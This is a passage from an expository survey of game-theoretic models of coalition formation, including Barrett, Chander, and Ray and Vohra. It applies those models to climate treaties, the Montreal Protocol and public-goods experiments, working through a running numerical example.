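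Barrett gets a similar result when countries meet repeatedly and can punish one another. Suppose the four parties in our example each make an effort of 4, and one then cuts its effort to 1. It gets 12.5 in that round instead of 8. If the others then give up cooperation for good, it gets 3.5 in every later round. With any number of parties, this threat prevents cheating if a payoff in the next round counts at least half as much as the same payoff now.

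Barrett objects that the parties would not carry out the threat, because once cooperation had broken down, all of them, including the punishers, would gain by agreeing to start again. Barrett therefore allows only renegotiation-proof punishments, meaning that the punishers do at least as well while they punish as they did under cooperation.

The FAO report applies this condition to rich countries that pay to conserve species in tropical countries. For three levels of conservation cost, Barrett calculated how many countries could sustain full cooperation and how much twenty countries would gain from it. The percentages in the last column follow from Barrett's formulas.

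| Cost of conservation | Most countries that can sustain full cooperation | Increase in twenty countries' joint payoff from full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 67% |
| One tenth of that | 7 | 2.6% |
| One hundredth | 23 | 0.03% |

When conservation is cheap, countries acting alone already pay for nearly all the conservation worth doing. All twenty can then cooperate fully, but they gain almost nothing from it.

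Barrett warns that these conclusions come from "rather special models", in which the countries are identical and the only reward or punishment is a change in effort. Barrett (1998) adds in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation varies with the problem, from fewer than three to 200 or more. Chander and Tulkens object to the assumption of identical countries, arguing that such models reduce an agreement to its number of signatories and reveal little about what happens to the environment.

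### What would keep a fourth party in

In the four-party game, a member of the grand coalition gets 8 and expects 9.5 if it leaves. To keep everyone in, the parties have to close this gap of 1.5 for all four at once.

Carraro and Siniscalco prove that, when countries are identical, the members of a stable coalition cannot enlarge it by paying outsiders to join unless some countries commit to cooperating. If the members of a trio commit, they can bring in four more parties. Each of the three gains 16 when the coalition grows to seven, which gives them 48 to spend. Each of the four newcomers would gain 12 by leaving, so it takes exactly 48 to keep them. For everyone to cooperate, about 60% of the countries would have to commit first. This remedy works because the committed countries can no longer leave, but it leaves unexplained why they would give up that option.

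**Thresholds.** The parties can agree that a treaty takes effect only when a certain number have joined, and lapses if membership falls below that number. With a threshold of four, a party that leaves the grand coalition expects 3.5 instead of 9.5, so it stays. Carraro and Siniscalco mention this possibility and cite the unanimity required by the Maastricht treaty, which founded the European Union. Such a clause makes the gamma assumption a rule of the treaty. But once a party had left, the other three would do better to waive the rule than to obey it, so a party that expects them to waive it still has a reason to leave.

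Without transfers, differences between countries do not help cooperation much. According to a study that Grabisch and colleagues review, large coalitions are then stable only if they include countries that gain a lot from emitting and suffer little from pollution, and these countries contribute little to the common effort.

With transfers, inequality can allow more than three parties to sustain full cooperation. Suppose a unit of effort is worth 5 to one of four parties and 1 to each of the others. Together they make efforts of 8 each and get 128 in all. The large party would get 57.5 if it alone left, and a small party would get 21.5. These amounts add up to 122, so the total of 128 is enough to give every party at least what it could get by leaving. When the four parties were identical, they needed 38 and had only 32. The large party has more to lose by leaving, because the others would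 cut their efforts from 8 to 3, so it can pay the small parties to stay. In this example, the four can hold together if the large party values effort at least 4.24 times as much as each of the others does.

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) proposes that a group of countries adopt a common minimum carbon price and put a tariff on all imports from countries that stay out. The tariff lowers the payoff of every outsider, whether it left the club or never joined. Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of the world economy with target prices from $12.50 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide. According to a summary by Perdana and Tyers (2020), without tariffs the countries make only minimal cuts, and even China, the United States and the European Union do best by staying out. With small tariffs, Nordhaus finds that a large club with substantial cuts can be stable. A report by the research institute IIASA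 (2014) on a lecture by Nordhaus adds that most regions would join at $25 or $50 per ton, but participation was harder to secure at $75 to $100.

The running example suggests why higher prices are harder to sustain. Suppose the club sets an effort e for each member and keeps to it when someone leaves. A member who leaves then gains (e − 1)²/2, which is 0.5 for an effort of 2, 2 for an effort of 3 and 4.5 for an effort of 4. A tariff that costs outsiders 1 is enough to enforce an effort of 2, but not 3 or 4.

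Members must also be willing to impose the tariff. Carraro and Siniscalco note that some countries may lose by carrying out sanctions. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. A coalition can instead offer its members something that outsiders cannot have, such as shared technology. This raises the payoff from membership, but the competitive advantage shrinks as more countries share the technology, so members may prefer to keep others out.

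**Exit costs.** A cost of leaving, such as damage to a country's reputation, affects only countries that have joined. Grabisch and colleagues study an example with four countries, in which pollution harms every country except country 4. Without an exit cost, only pairs of the affected countries are stable. Country 4 gets 3.076 in the grand coalition before any transfers and 4.5 outside it, so an exit cost of 1.424 is needed to keep it in. The other countries need a smaller exit cost to stay, so the grand coalition is stable at 1.424.

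Pairs also remain stable, because an exit cost gives outsiders no reason to join. In this model, countries join or leave one at a time, and the moves that bring the largest gains are the most likely. Even with the exit cost, the process ends with a pair 81% of the time and with the grand coalition 19% of the time. It reaches the grand coalition only if country 4 is the founder, because country 4 never gains by joining a coalition that others have started. Grabisch and colleagues argue that countries that look ahead would choose the path to the grand coalition, which can leave all of them at least as well off.

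### The same division, judged twice

This four-country example also shows exactly where the two schools part. When all four countries cooperate, they get 27.81 in total. Grabisch and colleagues divide this according to what each country adds as the coalition grows, averaged over the paths that lead to full cooperation. We can compare each country's share with its payoff if it left, ignoring exit costs:

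| Country | Share of the grand coalition's payoff | Payoff after leaving if the others stay together | Payoff after leaving if the others separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.94 | 13.33 | 11.57 |
| 2 | 7.44 | 7.83 | 6.07 |
| 3 | 2.94 | 3.33 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

If the others separate, no country or group of countries gains by leaving, so the division is in the gamma-core. If the others stay together, countries 1, 2 and 3 each gain about 0.4 by leaving, so the grand coalition is not internally stable. Changing the shares would not help, because the four countries could claim 29 between them. The schools disagree about which of the last two columns a country should look at before deciding whether to leave.

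Chander and Tulkens argue that it is irrational for the remaining members to tolerate free riding by an important country, and that they do better to threaten to separate. They concede that tolerance may be rational if the leaver is unimportant. This concession matters in the game with 100 identical parties. If one leaves, the other 99 get 4,901.5 each by staying together, only slightly less than the 5,000 they had before, but only 99.5 each if they separate. It is hard to believe they would give up nearly everything to punish one party.

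But a coalition of 99 also fails the test of internal stability, so a party that leaves a coalition of 100 cannot count on the other 99 to stay together.

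## Working out the outsiders' response instead of assuming it

When one party leaves a coalition of 100, the other 99 will regroup in whatever way suits them. A third school of theorists tries to work out how they will regroup, assuming they are as rational as the party that leaves. In their survey, Ray and Vohra call this the prediction problem.

Whether the remaining members split up after one leaves depends on their payoffs. When a firm leaves the three-firm cartel, the other two can earn 8 each as a cartel or 9 each as competitors, so they separate, as the gamma assumption predicts. The firm that left then gets 9 instead of the 12 it gave up. In the four-party game, the remaining three get 5.5 each together and 3.5 each apart, which suggests that they would stay together and that the gamma assumption is wrong there.

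### Solving the smallest game first

The recursive core extends this reasoning to any number of parties. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos credit it to Huang and Sjöström (2003) and Kóczy (2007). Kóczy (2002), in *The Core in the Presence of Externalities*, gives an early version in which the parties left behind are assumed to play a game similar to the original and reach an outcome in the new game's core whenever one exists. *The Core of a Partition Function Game* describes the new game as one with fewer parties, whose payoffs already include the effects of the coalition that left.

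The calculation runs from small groups to large ones:

1. If one party remains, it acts alone.
2. If two remain, compare what they get together with what they get apart, taking the grouping of everyone else as given.
3. If three remain, use the results for one and two parties to find what each coalition among them could get by leaving. Then look for a division that no coalition can improve on.
4. Continue in the same way until the group includes everyone.

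Suppose party 1 has left the four-party coalition. If party 2 left too, parties 3 and 4 would get 4 each as a pair and 3.5 each apart, so they would stay together and party 2 would get 5.5. Party 2 already gets 5.5 in the trio with parties 3 and 4, and a coalition leaves only if it strictly gains, so the trio stays together and party 1 can expect 9.5.

If two parties leave together, the other two get 6 each if they form a pair and 5.5 each if they stay separate, so they form a pair too. In this game the recursive method leads to the same result as the delta assumption, because the four parties' claims of 9.5 each add up to more than the 32 available.

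The other groupings are also unstable. A trio and a singleton together produce 26, so all four could gain by merging and sharing 32. Every arrangement gives some coalition a reason to change it, so the recursive core is empty.

This result depends on the tie at 5.5. If members of the trio could gain even slightly by leaving, the three would have no stable arrangement of their own, and party 1 could not use the method to work out what to expect.

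This happens with five parties. Because benefits are additive, when one party leaves, the other four face the four-party game again, with one extra unit of benefit each from the leaver's effort. As we just saw, that game has no stable outcome. In this case, Kóczy lets the leaver be either optimistic or pessimistic. Full cooperation gives each of the five parties 12.5. An optimist expects the other four to stay together, which would give it 16.5, so it leaves, while a pessimist expects them to separate, which would give it 4.5, so it stays. The outcome therefore depends again on the choice between the delta and gamma assumptions. Kóczy claims only that the recursive definition makes the core less sensitive to such assumptions.

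### Why enforceable agreements can fail

Many economists, following Ronald Coase, expect people to exploit every possible gain from cooperation if they know all the relevant facts and can enforce their agreements. *Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (Ray and Vohra, 1997) shows that three or more parties can fail to do so even under these conditions.

In this model, all parties begin in one coalition. Any group can leave its coalition to form a new one, but coalitions can never merge. The members of a coalition can enforce whatever they agree on, but they have no agreement with other coalitions. Before a group leaves, it looks ahead to an arrangement that no further group would leave.

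In the four-party game, a trio and a singleton form such an arrangement because of the tie. Two pairs form another, since a party that left its pair would get 5.5 instead of 6. The grand coalition is not stable, because one party can leave and be sure of getting 9.5. Enforcement does not help, because a contract binds only the parties that sign it, and each party would rather let the other three sign.

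Ray and Vohra calculated the outcome for cartels among up to nine firms. A cartel of all the firms can last if there are up to four firms, or nine, but not if there are five to eight.

An example without ties comes from Eric Maskin's 2003 presidential address to the Econometric Society. *Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities* (de Clippel and Serrano, 2008) analyses it as follows. Three parties together produce 24. A pair produces 12, 13 or 14, depending on who is in it, and the party outside the pair gets 9 without contributing. If all three separate, each gets nothing. The parties first choose whom to negotiate with and then divide what their coalition produces according to a fixed rule, which gives them 7.5, 8 and 8.5 if all three cooperate.

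Whoever chooses first stays out, because the other two will form a pair rather than get nothing. The total is then between 21 and 23 instead of 24. Dividing the 24 differently would not persuade all three to join, because each party would need 9, which adds up to 27. If the party outside a pair got nothing, full cooperation would be the best choice for every party, whatever the others did, so the externality is the only reason cooperation fails in this example.

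Maskin concluded that outcomes may be inefficient when externalities are positive, and that full cooperation results when they are absent or negative, but his proof covers only three parties. De Clippel and Serrano found a four-party game without externalities in which Maskin's bargaining procedure produces 110 out of a possible 120, so the absence of externalities does not guarantee full cooperation.

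Isa Hafalir (2007) designed other bargaining procedures that lead to an efficient outcome with or without externalities. De Clippel and Serrano reply that parties may prefer not to bargain with everyone. A procedure that guarantees full cooperation among its participants cannot help much if a party gains by staying out.

It is also not enough that every merger benefits the parties that merge, as it does in the four-party game. *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities* (Montero, 2021) studies negotiations in which the next party to make an offer is chosen at random. If every merger benefits the parties that merge, the parties agree without delay, but they may still agree on an inefficient grouping. In the four-party game, if the parties lose little by waiting, the party with the first offer would have to give the others about 8 each to form a coalition of all four, and could keep about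 8 itself. It would get 9.5 by staying out.

### Why five parties can succeed where four fail

In their 2001 paper, Ray and Vohra replace the negotiating rooms with a sequence of offers. One party proposes a coalition. If everyone invited accepts, the coalition forms and leaves the negotiations, and one of the remaining parties makes the next proposal. Once formed, a coalition cannot break up or take in new members.

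Each proposer predicts how the remaining parties will group themselves. If one of five parties stood alone, the other four would split into one party alone and a group of three. The first party would then get 10.5, less than the 12.5 it gets under full cooperation, so all five can cooperate, although full cooperation fails when there are only four parties.

The table compares full cooperation with the best alternative for whoever makes the first proposal.

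| Number of parties | Best alternative | Payoff per member of the first coalition | Payoff per party if all cooperate | Do all cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One alone, then a pair | 4.5 | 4.5 | Yes (tie) |
| 4 | One alone, then a trio | 9.5 | 8 | No |
| 5 | A pair, then a trio | 11 | 12.5 | Yes |
| 6 | One alone, then a group of five | 25.5 | 18 | No |
| 7 | A pair, then a group of five | 27 | 24.5 | No |
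| 8 | A trio, then a group of five | 29.5 | 32 | Yes |

Six parties do not all cooperate, because one can stay out and be sure that the other five will cooperate. After eight, the next numbers of parties that allow full cooperation are 13 and 20. Ray and Vohra break the tie at three in favour of the larger coalition. They get the same groupings without this tie-breaking rule in a more general model, where parties can divide payoffs as they like and delay slightly reduces their value.

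Even when full cooperation fails in this model, much cooperation remains. Ray and Vohra prove that with these payoffs the parties always achieve more than a third of the largest possible total, and that 100 parties form at most seven coalitions. For 100 parties, their rule produces coalitions of 74, 20 and 5, with one party left alone. These coalitions achieve 76% of the possible gain from cooperation, whereas the single coalition of three that Barrett's model predicts achieves 0.12%.

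This also shows what the other 99 do if one party leaves. They divide into groups of 74, 20 and 5, rather than staying together or separating completely. The leaver gets 5,901.5, which is much less than it would get if the 99 stayed together but more than the 5,000 it would get under full cooperation, so it still has a reason to leave.

### What happens if the parties can renegotiate

After one of four parties has chosen to stand alone, the other three have a reason to reopen the negotiations. They get 16.5 between them and the leaver gets 9.5, but all four together could get 32. Ray and Vohra suggest that the three could offer the leaver 14 and keep 18, or 6 each, which would make everyone better off.

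The three cannot prevent the departure by making this offer in advance, because any of the four could demand the same treatment. One party has to leave first and is then rewarded for leaving, and full cooperation returns on unequal terms.

Ray and Vohra consider how easily a party could reverse its decision to stand alone. If a region builds dirty factories that are too expensive to rebuild, the inefficient grouping lasts. If it can add pollution controls later at moderate cost, renegotiation is more likely. A party might even declare before an international court that it will sign nothing that gives it less than it gets alone. It can easily drop that commitment once the others offer enough, but the commitment still shifts the division of gains in its favour. Montero notes that in models with costless renegotiation the parties eventually reach an efficient outcome, but that the power to take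 irreversible actions can prevent this.

### Chander's case for splitting up

In *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, a 2003 working paper published in revised form in 2007, Chander accepts that the outsiders' response needs a justification and argues that the gamma assumption has one. Chander assumes that coalitions can merge or break apart freely, care only about their final payoffs, and leave only if they gain. Chander then shows that the remaining parties have an incentive to break up into singletons, and that the grand coalition is the only stable arrangement.

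The reasoning uses a farsighted chain, a series of departures and mergers in which everyone who moves compares their present payoff with what they will get at the end. In the four-party game, it could run like this:

1. Party 1 leaves and gets 9.5, while the other three get 5.5 each.
2. Party 2 leaves the trio and still gets 5.5.
3. Party 3 leaves the remaining pair and falls from 4 to 3.5. All four are now separate and get 3.5 each.
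4. All four reunite and get 8 each.

Parties 2 and 3 end up with more than they had before they moved. Party 1 is back where it started, so it had no reason to leave. The trio temporarily gives up 5.5 each because party 1 will not return for 8 while it gets 9.5, but will once it gets 3.5.

Chander (2015), in *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games*, proves a general version. When parties are identical, equal shares are stable in this farsighted sense if the grand coalition of all parties produces the largest total payoff and, in every partition, each member of a larger coalition gets less than each member of a smaller one. The four-party game meets both conditions. Chander also assumes that a party prefers the grand coalition when it would get the same payoff elsewhere.

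This theory ignores what the parties lose while they are apart, and how much that matters depends on how long the separation lasts. In the four-party game, each of the three loses 2 per round while they are separate and gains 2.5 per round after everyone reunites. A one-round separation is worthwhile for them if a payoff in the next round counts at least 4/9 as much as the same payoff now. For a five-round separation, that fraction rises to 0.85. So parties that care about the future could rationally split up if they were confident that the leaver would return soon.

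The survey by Ray and Vohra contains some support for this from the other side of the debate. They consider three parties whose agreements last for one period at a time. Each gets 12 if all cooperate. If one leaves, it gets 16 and the others get 7 each, and if all separate they get 6 each. The two left behind are willing to separate, because each loses only 1 and all three then reunite. The leaver gains 4 in one period and loses 6 in the next, so it stays if it values the next period more than two thirds as much as the present one. But the result depends on how much a party gains by leaving. If the leaver got 19, it would gain 7 and then lose 6, so it would leave however patient it was.

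Ray and Vohra also assume that when everyone is separate, the first chance to form a coalition goes to all three parties together. Without this rule, one party could hold out again and wait for the other two to form a pair. Chander deals with this problem with a repeated game. All parties start separate and announce which coalition they want to join. If they all remain separate, they try again, but if any coalition forms, the game ends. Three parties that formed a trio would therefore have to settle for 5.5 each, while staying separate would keep open the chance of getting 8.

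In Ray and Vohra's 2001 model, by contrast, a party that stands alone has made a final choice. The other three cannot bring it back by separating, so they might as well cooperate. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which decisions the parties can reverse. Chander's argument is strongest if a party that leaves can easily return and a smaller coalition cannot easily expand.

Another difficulty is that Chander's theorem doesn't settle the terms on which a leaver returns. In the four-party game, his general conditions hold for any division of 32 that gives every party at least 3.5, every pair at least 8 and every trio at least 16.5. Equal shares of 8 satisfy them, but so does the division of 14, 6, 6 and 6 that Ray and Vohra obtain by renegotiation. Leaving is pointless if everyone expects to return to equal shares, but very attractive if everyone expects the leaver to end up with 14.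 The theorem shows that either expectation can sustain itself, but not which one the other parties hold.

### Acting on probabilities

A party could form reasonable expectations about the outsiders' response instead of predicting it exactly. Francis Bloch and Anne van den Nouweland (2014) derive such expectations from axioms, or general requirements that the expectations should meet. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's model, a party that leaves assigns a probability to each way the remaining parties could group themselves. They see these probabilities partly as a rule of thumb for parties that cannot work out what everyone else will do. With ten parties, the nine that remain after one leaves can group themselves in 21,147 ways.

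In the four-party game, a party considering leaving the grand coalition might expect the other three to stay together with probability p and otherwise to break up completely. It then stays if p is at most 0.75. If it instead expects two of the three to stay together whenever the trio breaks up, it would get 5.5 in that case, and the limit on p falls to 0.625.

The limit also depends on the number of parties. For n parties and a complete break-up as the alternative, it is

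(n − 1) / (2(n − 2)).

This gives 0.67 for five parties, 0.56 for ten and just over 0.5 for 100. So a larger agreement is more vulnerable to the belief that the others will stay together, although that belief is also harder to justify in a larger group.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos build their main result on a similar idea. They argue that outsiders find it harder to coordinate as their number grows, so a leaver should give less weight to partitions with only a few large coalitions. If this effect is strong enough, the core is never empty. But their proof requires the expected payoff from leaving to fall by a certain proportion with each additional party. In the running example, this payoff rises even for a leaver who is sure that the others will separate, from 2.5 with three parties to 3.5 with four and 4.5 with five. Their theorem therefore does not cover this game, although the game's core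 is not empty if the leaver's p is low enough.

A party that wanted a better founded estimate of p could begin with what others have done after earlier departures.

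## What the others do when a party leaves: treaties and experiments

Countries have walked away from climate agreements several times since 2001, and players in laboratory experiments often face partners who refuse to cooperate. Both kinds of evidence bear on what the remaining parties do next. The four-party game is a poor guide to this evidence, because two of the three schools expect the same trio in it. With five parties their predictions differ:

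| After one of five parties leaves | Effort of the remaining four | Total effort | Leaver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| They separate (gamma assumption) | 1 each | 5 | 4.5 |
| They carry on together (internal stability) | 4 each | 17 | 16.5 |
| They regroup (Ray and Vohra's 2001 model) | 3 each for a trio, 1 for the fourth | 11 | 10.5 |

Each party made an effort of 5 before the departure, so the remaining parties do less in every case, even if they carry on together. The coalition can also break up without anyone else formally leaving, because countries can keep attending the meetings while cutting their effort to what serves their own interest. For each exit, we therefore need to know whether others left, whether they weakened their targets, and whether their emissions changed.

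### Kyoto without the United States and Canada

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on the emissions of industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001. The United States was therefore never a party, but the other countries had negotiated their own targets expecting it to take part.

Some people saw the American decision as a reason to do less. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, give two examples. Australia's environment minister, Robert Hill, did not think "the Kyoto Protocol will succeed without the United States". In 2006 a Dutch advisory council told its government not to stick too tightly to the Kyoto criteria, partly because large countries such as the United States had not ratified. Australia stayed out until 2007. But the European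 Union, Japan and Canada ratified in 2002 and Russia in 2004, and the protocol took effect in 2005.

The headline targets stayed the same, but some became easier to meet. The protocol could take effect only if it covered 55% of the industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for about 36% and Russia for about 17%, so after the American withdrawal Russia could block the treaty. At two conferences in 2001, the remaining countries agreed on generous credits for carbon stored in forests, with large allowances for Japan, Canada and Russia. Negotiators had discussed such credits before the United States withdrew, so the withdrawal explains only part of the concession. Still, the threshold mainly gave bargaining power to countries whose membership the others needed, although one more refusal could have caused the treaty to collapse.

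The effect on emissions is harder to judge. All 36 countries that took full part in the first period met their targets, nine of them by buying credits. But emissions in eastern Europe had collapsed along with its heavy industry in the 1990s, long before the limits applied, and the 2008 recession reduced them further. The American withdrawal also removed the largest likely buyer of emission permits. That made permits cheaper, so other countries could meet the same targets with less effort at home.

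Canada is a clearer case of exit, because it had ratified the protocol. It had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they were well above that level when it announced its withdrawal in December 2011. Grabisch and colleagues cite this case and the American exit from the Paris Agreement as evidence that countries do leave agreements they have signed. The protocol's penalty gave Canada little reason to stay, because a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, and it could avoid this by leaving.

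No other country withdrew after Canada. Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. Japan and Russia had announced their refusal before Canada withdrew, so this apparent partial break-up was not simply a response to Canada's exit. The European Union kept its target of a 20% cut by 2020, which it had already written into law. Canada's withdrawal took effect only two weeks before the first period ended, so we can learn almost nothing about the other members' response from their emissions in that period.

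### Two exits from the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and is supposed to submit a stronger one every five years. President Donald Trump announced the first American withdrawal in June 2017. It took effect in November 2020, and the United States rejoined in February 2021.

No other country left during that time, and Nicaragua and Syria joined. In December 2020 Brazil and Mexico submitted revised targets that allowed higher emissions than their original ones, while the European Union raised its planned cut for 2030 from 40% to 55%. The pandemic reduced emissions so much in 2020 that we cannot use that year's emissions to judge how governments responded to the American exit.

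The United States' second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026), the country is also due to leave the UN climate convention in 2027. Rejoining the agreement would then take longer than it did in 2021, because only members of the convention can belong to it. Eighteen members of the House of Representatives went to the November 2026 climate conference in Türkiye to press for renewed cooperation, but their visit did not change the country's legal position.

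The other countries mostly went on submitting targets. The Mail & Guardian reported that by late 2025 ten members of the G20 group of large economies had submitted or announced targets for 2035, although one was the American target that Trump had abandoned. None had strengthened its target for 2030. By October 2026 around two thirds of all countries had submitted new pledges, according to text from the UN Environment Programme in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

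These pledges neither collapsed nor improved much. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as a year earlier. It lists Canada and New Zealand, along with the United States, as countries rolling back their climate policies. But it also describes global climate action as stalled for five years in a row. The stall began at about the time the United States rejoined, so the second US exit cannot have caused it.

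Money may be a weaker point than targets. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, blamed rich countries for blocking climate finance at the conference in Türkiye and said the meeting ended with few meaningful commitments (*COP31 Ends Chaotically as Rich Nations Torpedo Climate Finance*, 2026).

Emissions in 2025 give no sign of a general break-up either. ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) reports UNEP's finding that American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, while every other top-20 economy cut its emissions or at least slowed their growth. Emissions rose in 124 countries by a total of 189 million tonnes, of which the 123 countries other than the United States added only 56 million. But one year is a short test, and many things besides treaties affect emissions. *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) attributes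 the American rise to a cold winter and electricity demand from new AI data centres.

This record can be evidence for the view that the others carry on, and against the gamma assumption, only if the members were making a joint effort that they could have abandoned. Suppose the five parties in our example had signed a treaty that let each choose its own effort, and each had pledged 1, the effort it would make without a treaty. If one then left, the rest would continue at 1 whether they saw themselves as a coalition or as separate parties, so all three schools would predict the same thing.

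Countries' efforts under the Paris Agreement may go little beyond national self-interest, though how far is unknown. UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), fully implementing the pledges would cut emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035, while UNEP's lowest feasible path back to 1.5°C requires a cut of 45%. So after the United States left, the remaining members either kept up a real joint effort, which would count against the gamma assumption, or had little joint effort to give up.

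The American return in 2021 is harder to reconcile with Chander's argument that the remaining parties break up in order to bring the leaver back. The others had stayed together, and the United States returned because it had elected a different president, but none of the models includes elections.

### Making it costly to stay out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its members to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It bans them from trading these chemicals, and some products that contain them, with countries outside the treaty. Since 1991, richer members have paid into a fund that covers developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members had agreed to create the fund. By 2009, every member state of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

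These measures change the payoffs, so the treaty depends less on what members would do after an exit. In the four-party game, a trade ban that lowers an outsider's payoff by 1.5 removes the incentive to leave, even for a party that is sure the others will carry on. Nordhaus's climate clubs rely on the same principle. A trade ban also hurts outsiders more as membership grows, because they have fewer countries left to trade with.

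But the trade rules explain only part of the protocol's success. Substitutes turned out to be fairly cheap, and the United States expected to gain from phasing out the chemicals even if it acted alone. No country has left the treaty, so it doesn't show how members would respond to an exit either. The closest case came in 1995, when Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending production. The other members kept to their own phase-outs, restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals and helped pay to close its factories. They had good reason to continue their phase-outs, since resuming production would have harmed them too.

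### Refusing to join in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can fix the payoffs and repeat the same situation many times. Kosfeld and colleagues put students in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points and could contribute them to a common project. For each point anyone contributed, every player received 0.4 points in one version of the game and 0.65 in the other. A player who cared only about their own points would contribute nothing, although the group would earn the most if everyone contributed everything.

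Before contributing, players could form an agreement. Each player said whether they were willing to commit to contributing everything. Those who were willing then learned how many they were and voted on whether to go ahead. The agreement took effect only if the vote was unanimous, and it cost its members 2 points in total. Players who had declined to commit could still contribute nothing.

When three players were willing and the fourth was not, the three usually did not go ahead, even though doing so would have earned them more points. In the 0.4 version, they would have got about 23 points each, compared with 20 if nobody contributed, while the holdout would have got 44. They went ahead in only 23% of cases. In the 0.65 version, going ahead would have raised their payoff from 20 to about 38, and they still did so in only 37% of cases. When all four were willing, the agreement went ahead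 69% of the time in the 0.4 version and 91% in the 0.65 version.

Everyone was therefore included in 83% of the agreements that took effect in the first version and 68% in the second. Economic theory had predicted agreements of three players in the first version and two in the second, the smallest that would be profitable for their members. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to fairness. Many players would rather have no agreement than one that lets somebody else free-ride.

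This seems to support the gamma assumption, because the willing players gave up a profitable agreement when one player stayed out. However, the result depends on group size. In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (2025), Detemple and Kosfeld reported a similar experiment with groups of four, eight and twelve. They adjusted the payoffs so that an agreement among half the group was just profitable at every size. In the table, an agreement is "nearly complete" if at least three quarters of the players, but not all, were willing to join.

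| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which an agreement took effect | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Share of attempts in which everyone was willing | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Nearly complete agreements that went ahead | 44% | 11% | 13% |
| Holdouts who joined in the round after a nearly complete agreement failed | 45% | 28% | 28% |

Most players in the larger groups did not object to nearly complete agreements. About a fifth of players always voted against them, whatever the size of the group. One vote was enough to block an agreement, and a larger group was more likely to contain at least one of these players.

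The voting rule therefore matters a great deal. In the groups of four, when one player held out, each of the other three voted to go ahead 76% of the time. If they voted independently at that rate, all three would vote in favour 44% of the time, which is what Detemple and Kosfeld observed. If two of the three votes had been enough, the same votes would have approved the agreement about 85% of the time.

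We can use these figures as a rough estimate of the probability p that the other three parties in the four-party game stay together after one leaves. A party gains by leaving only if p is above 75%. It gets 8 if it stays. If p is 44%, it expects 6.1 from leaving, so it stays, and if p is 85%, it expects 8.6, so it leaves. These estimates assume that people would vote the same way under either rule and with different payoffs, which calls for some caution. *Public-Goods Games with Endogenous Institution-Formation* compares voting rules in larger groups and finds that when a plurality of votes was enough, more of the proposed agreements took effect, but players proposed fewer of them, and contributions did not change significantly.

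Players could also block an agreement as a calculated attempt to bring in the holdout, as in Chander's theory. In Detemple and Kosfeld's groups of four, three willing players would get 17 points each if they went ahead without the fourth, 10 if they refused and nobody contributed, and 23 if all four took part. By refusing, each of the three loses 7 points in that round but gains 6 in every later round if the holdout joins and stays. If refusing had a 45% chance of success, the expected gain would exceed the loss within three later rounds.

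In a group of twelve with one holdout, refusing the agreement means losing 11 points to gain only 2 per round if the refusal succeeds. With a 28% chance of success, recovering the loss would take 20 further rounds, but the whole game lasts only 20. If calculation explained the refusals, players in larger groups should vote against nearly complete agreements less often. Detemple and Kosfeld found no significant difference in the share of players who always voted against such agreements, which suggests that dislike of free riding is the better explanation.

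*On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) reports an experiment that is closer to the theory of self-enforcing treaties. It used groups of ten and payoffs of the same form as in our running example, so Barrett's limit of three applies. Players decided whether to join a coalition, and members could not call it off if few others joined.

As the theory predicts, only a few players joined when members had to do what was best for the coalition. The theory predicted six members for a version with lower required contributions, but no more players joined than in the first version. More joined when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal bound them all, but members were then less willing to contribute much while others stayed outside. *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014),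 by the same economists, concludes that voluntary coalitions achieve less cooperation than a rule that forces everyone to take part.

The contrast with Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment suggests that participation depends on whether the willing players can cancel an agreement after seeing who has stayed out. When they could cancel, they often did, and full participation was common. When the coalition had to carry on regardless, few players joined. Each school's prediction did fairly well under the rule that matched its assumption. But the two experiments also differed in group size and payoffs, and in groups of twelve, players reached hardly any agreements even when they could cancel.

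### Observing an actual exit

These experiments measure how players respond to someone who will not join. Each round starts afresh, so a player who joined in one round and stayed out of the next has in effect left. The published rates combine such players with those who had never joined, but people may react differently to a partner who breaks up a working agreement than to one who never joined.

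An experiment with the five-party payoffs could test which prediction is right. All five players would start in an agreement, one would leave, and each of the others would then be free to stay or go. The experiment would have two versions, and the leaver could return in a later round in only one of them. If the remaining four cut their effort to 1 only when the leaver could return, that would support Chander's account. If they did so in both versions, resentment of free riding would be a better explanation. If they each chose an effort of 4, that would support the assumption behind internal stability. If a second player left and the other three settled at an effort of 3, Ray and Vohra's prediction would be right.

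The equivalent among treaties would be an agreement that requires costly effort from its members and then loses an important member that is free to return. The relevant evidence would be how much the remaining members cut their effort before that member came back.

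## Whether gains can be shared, with payments and without

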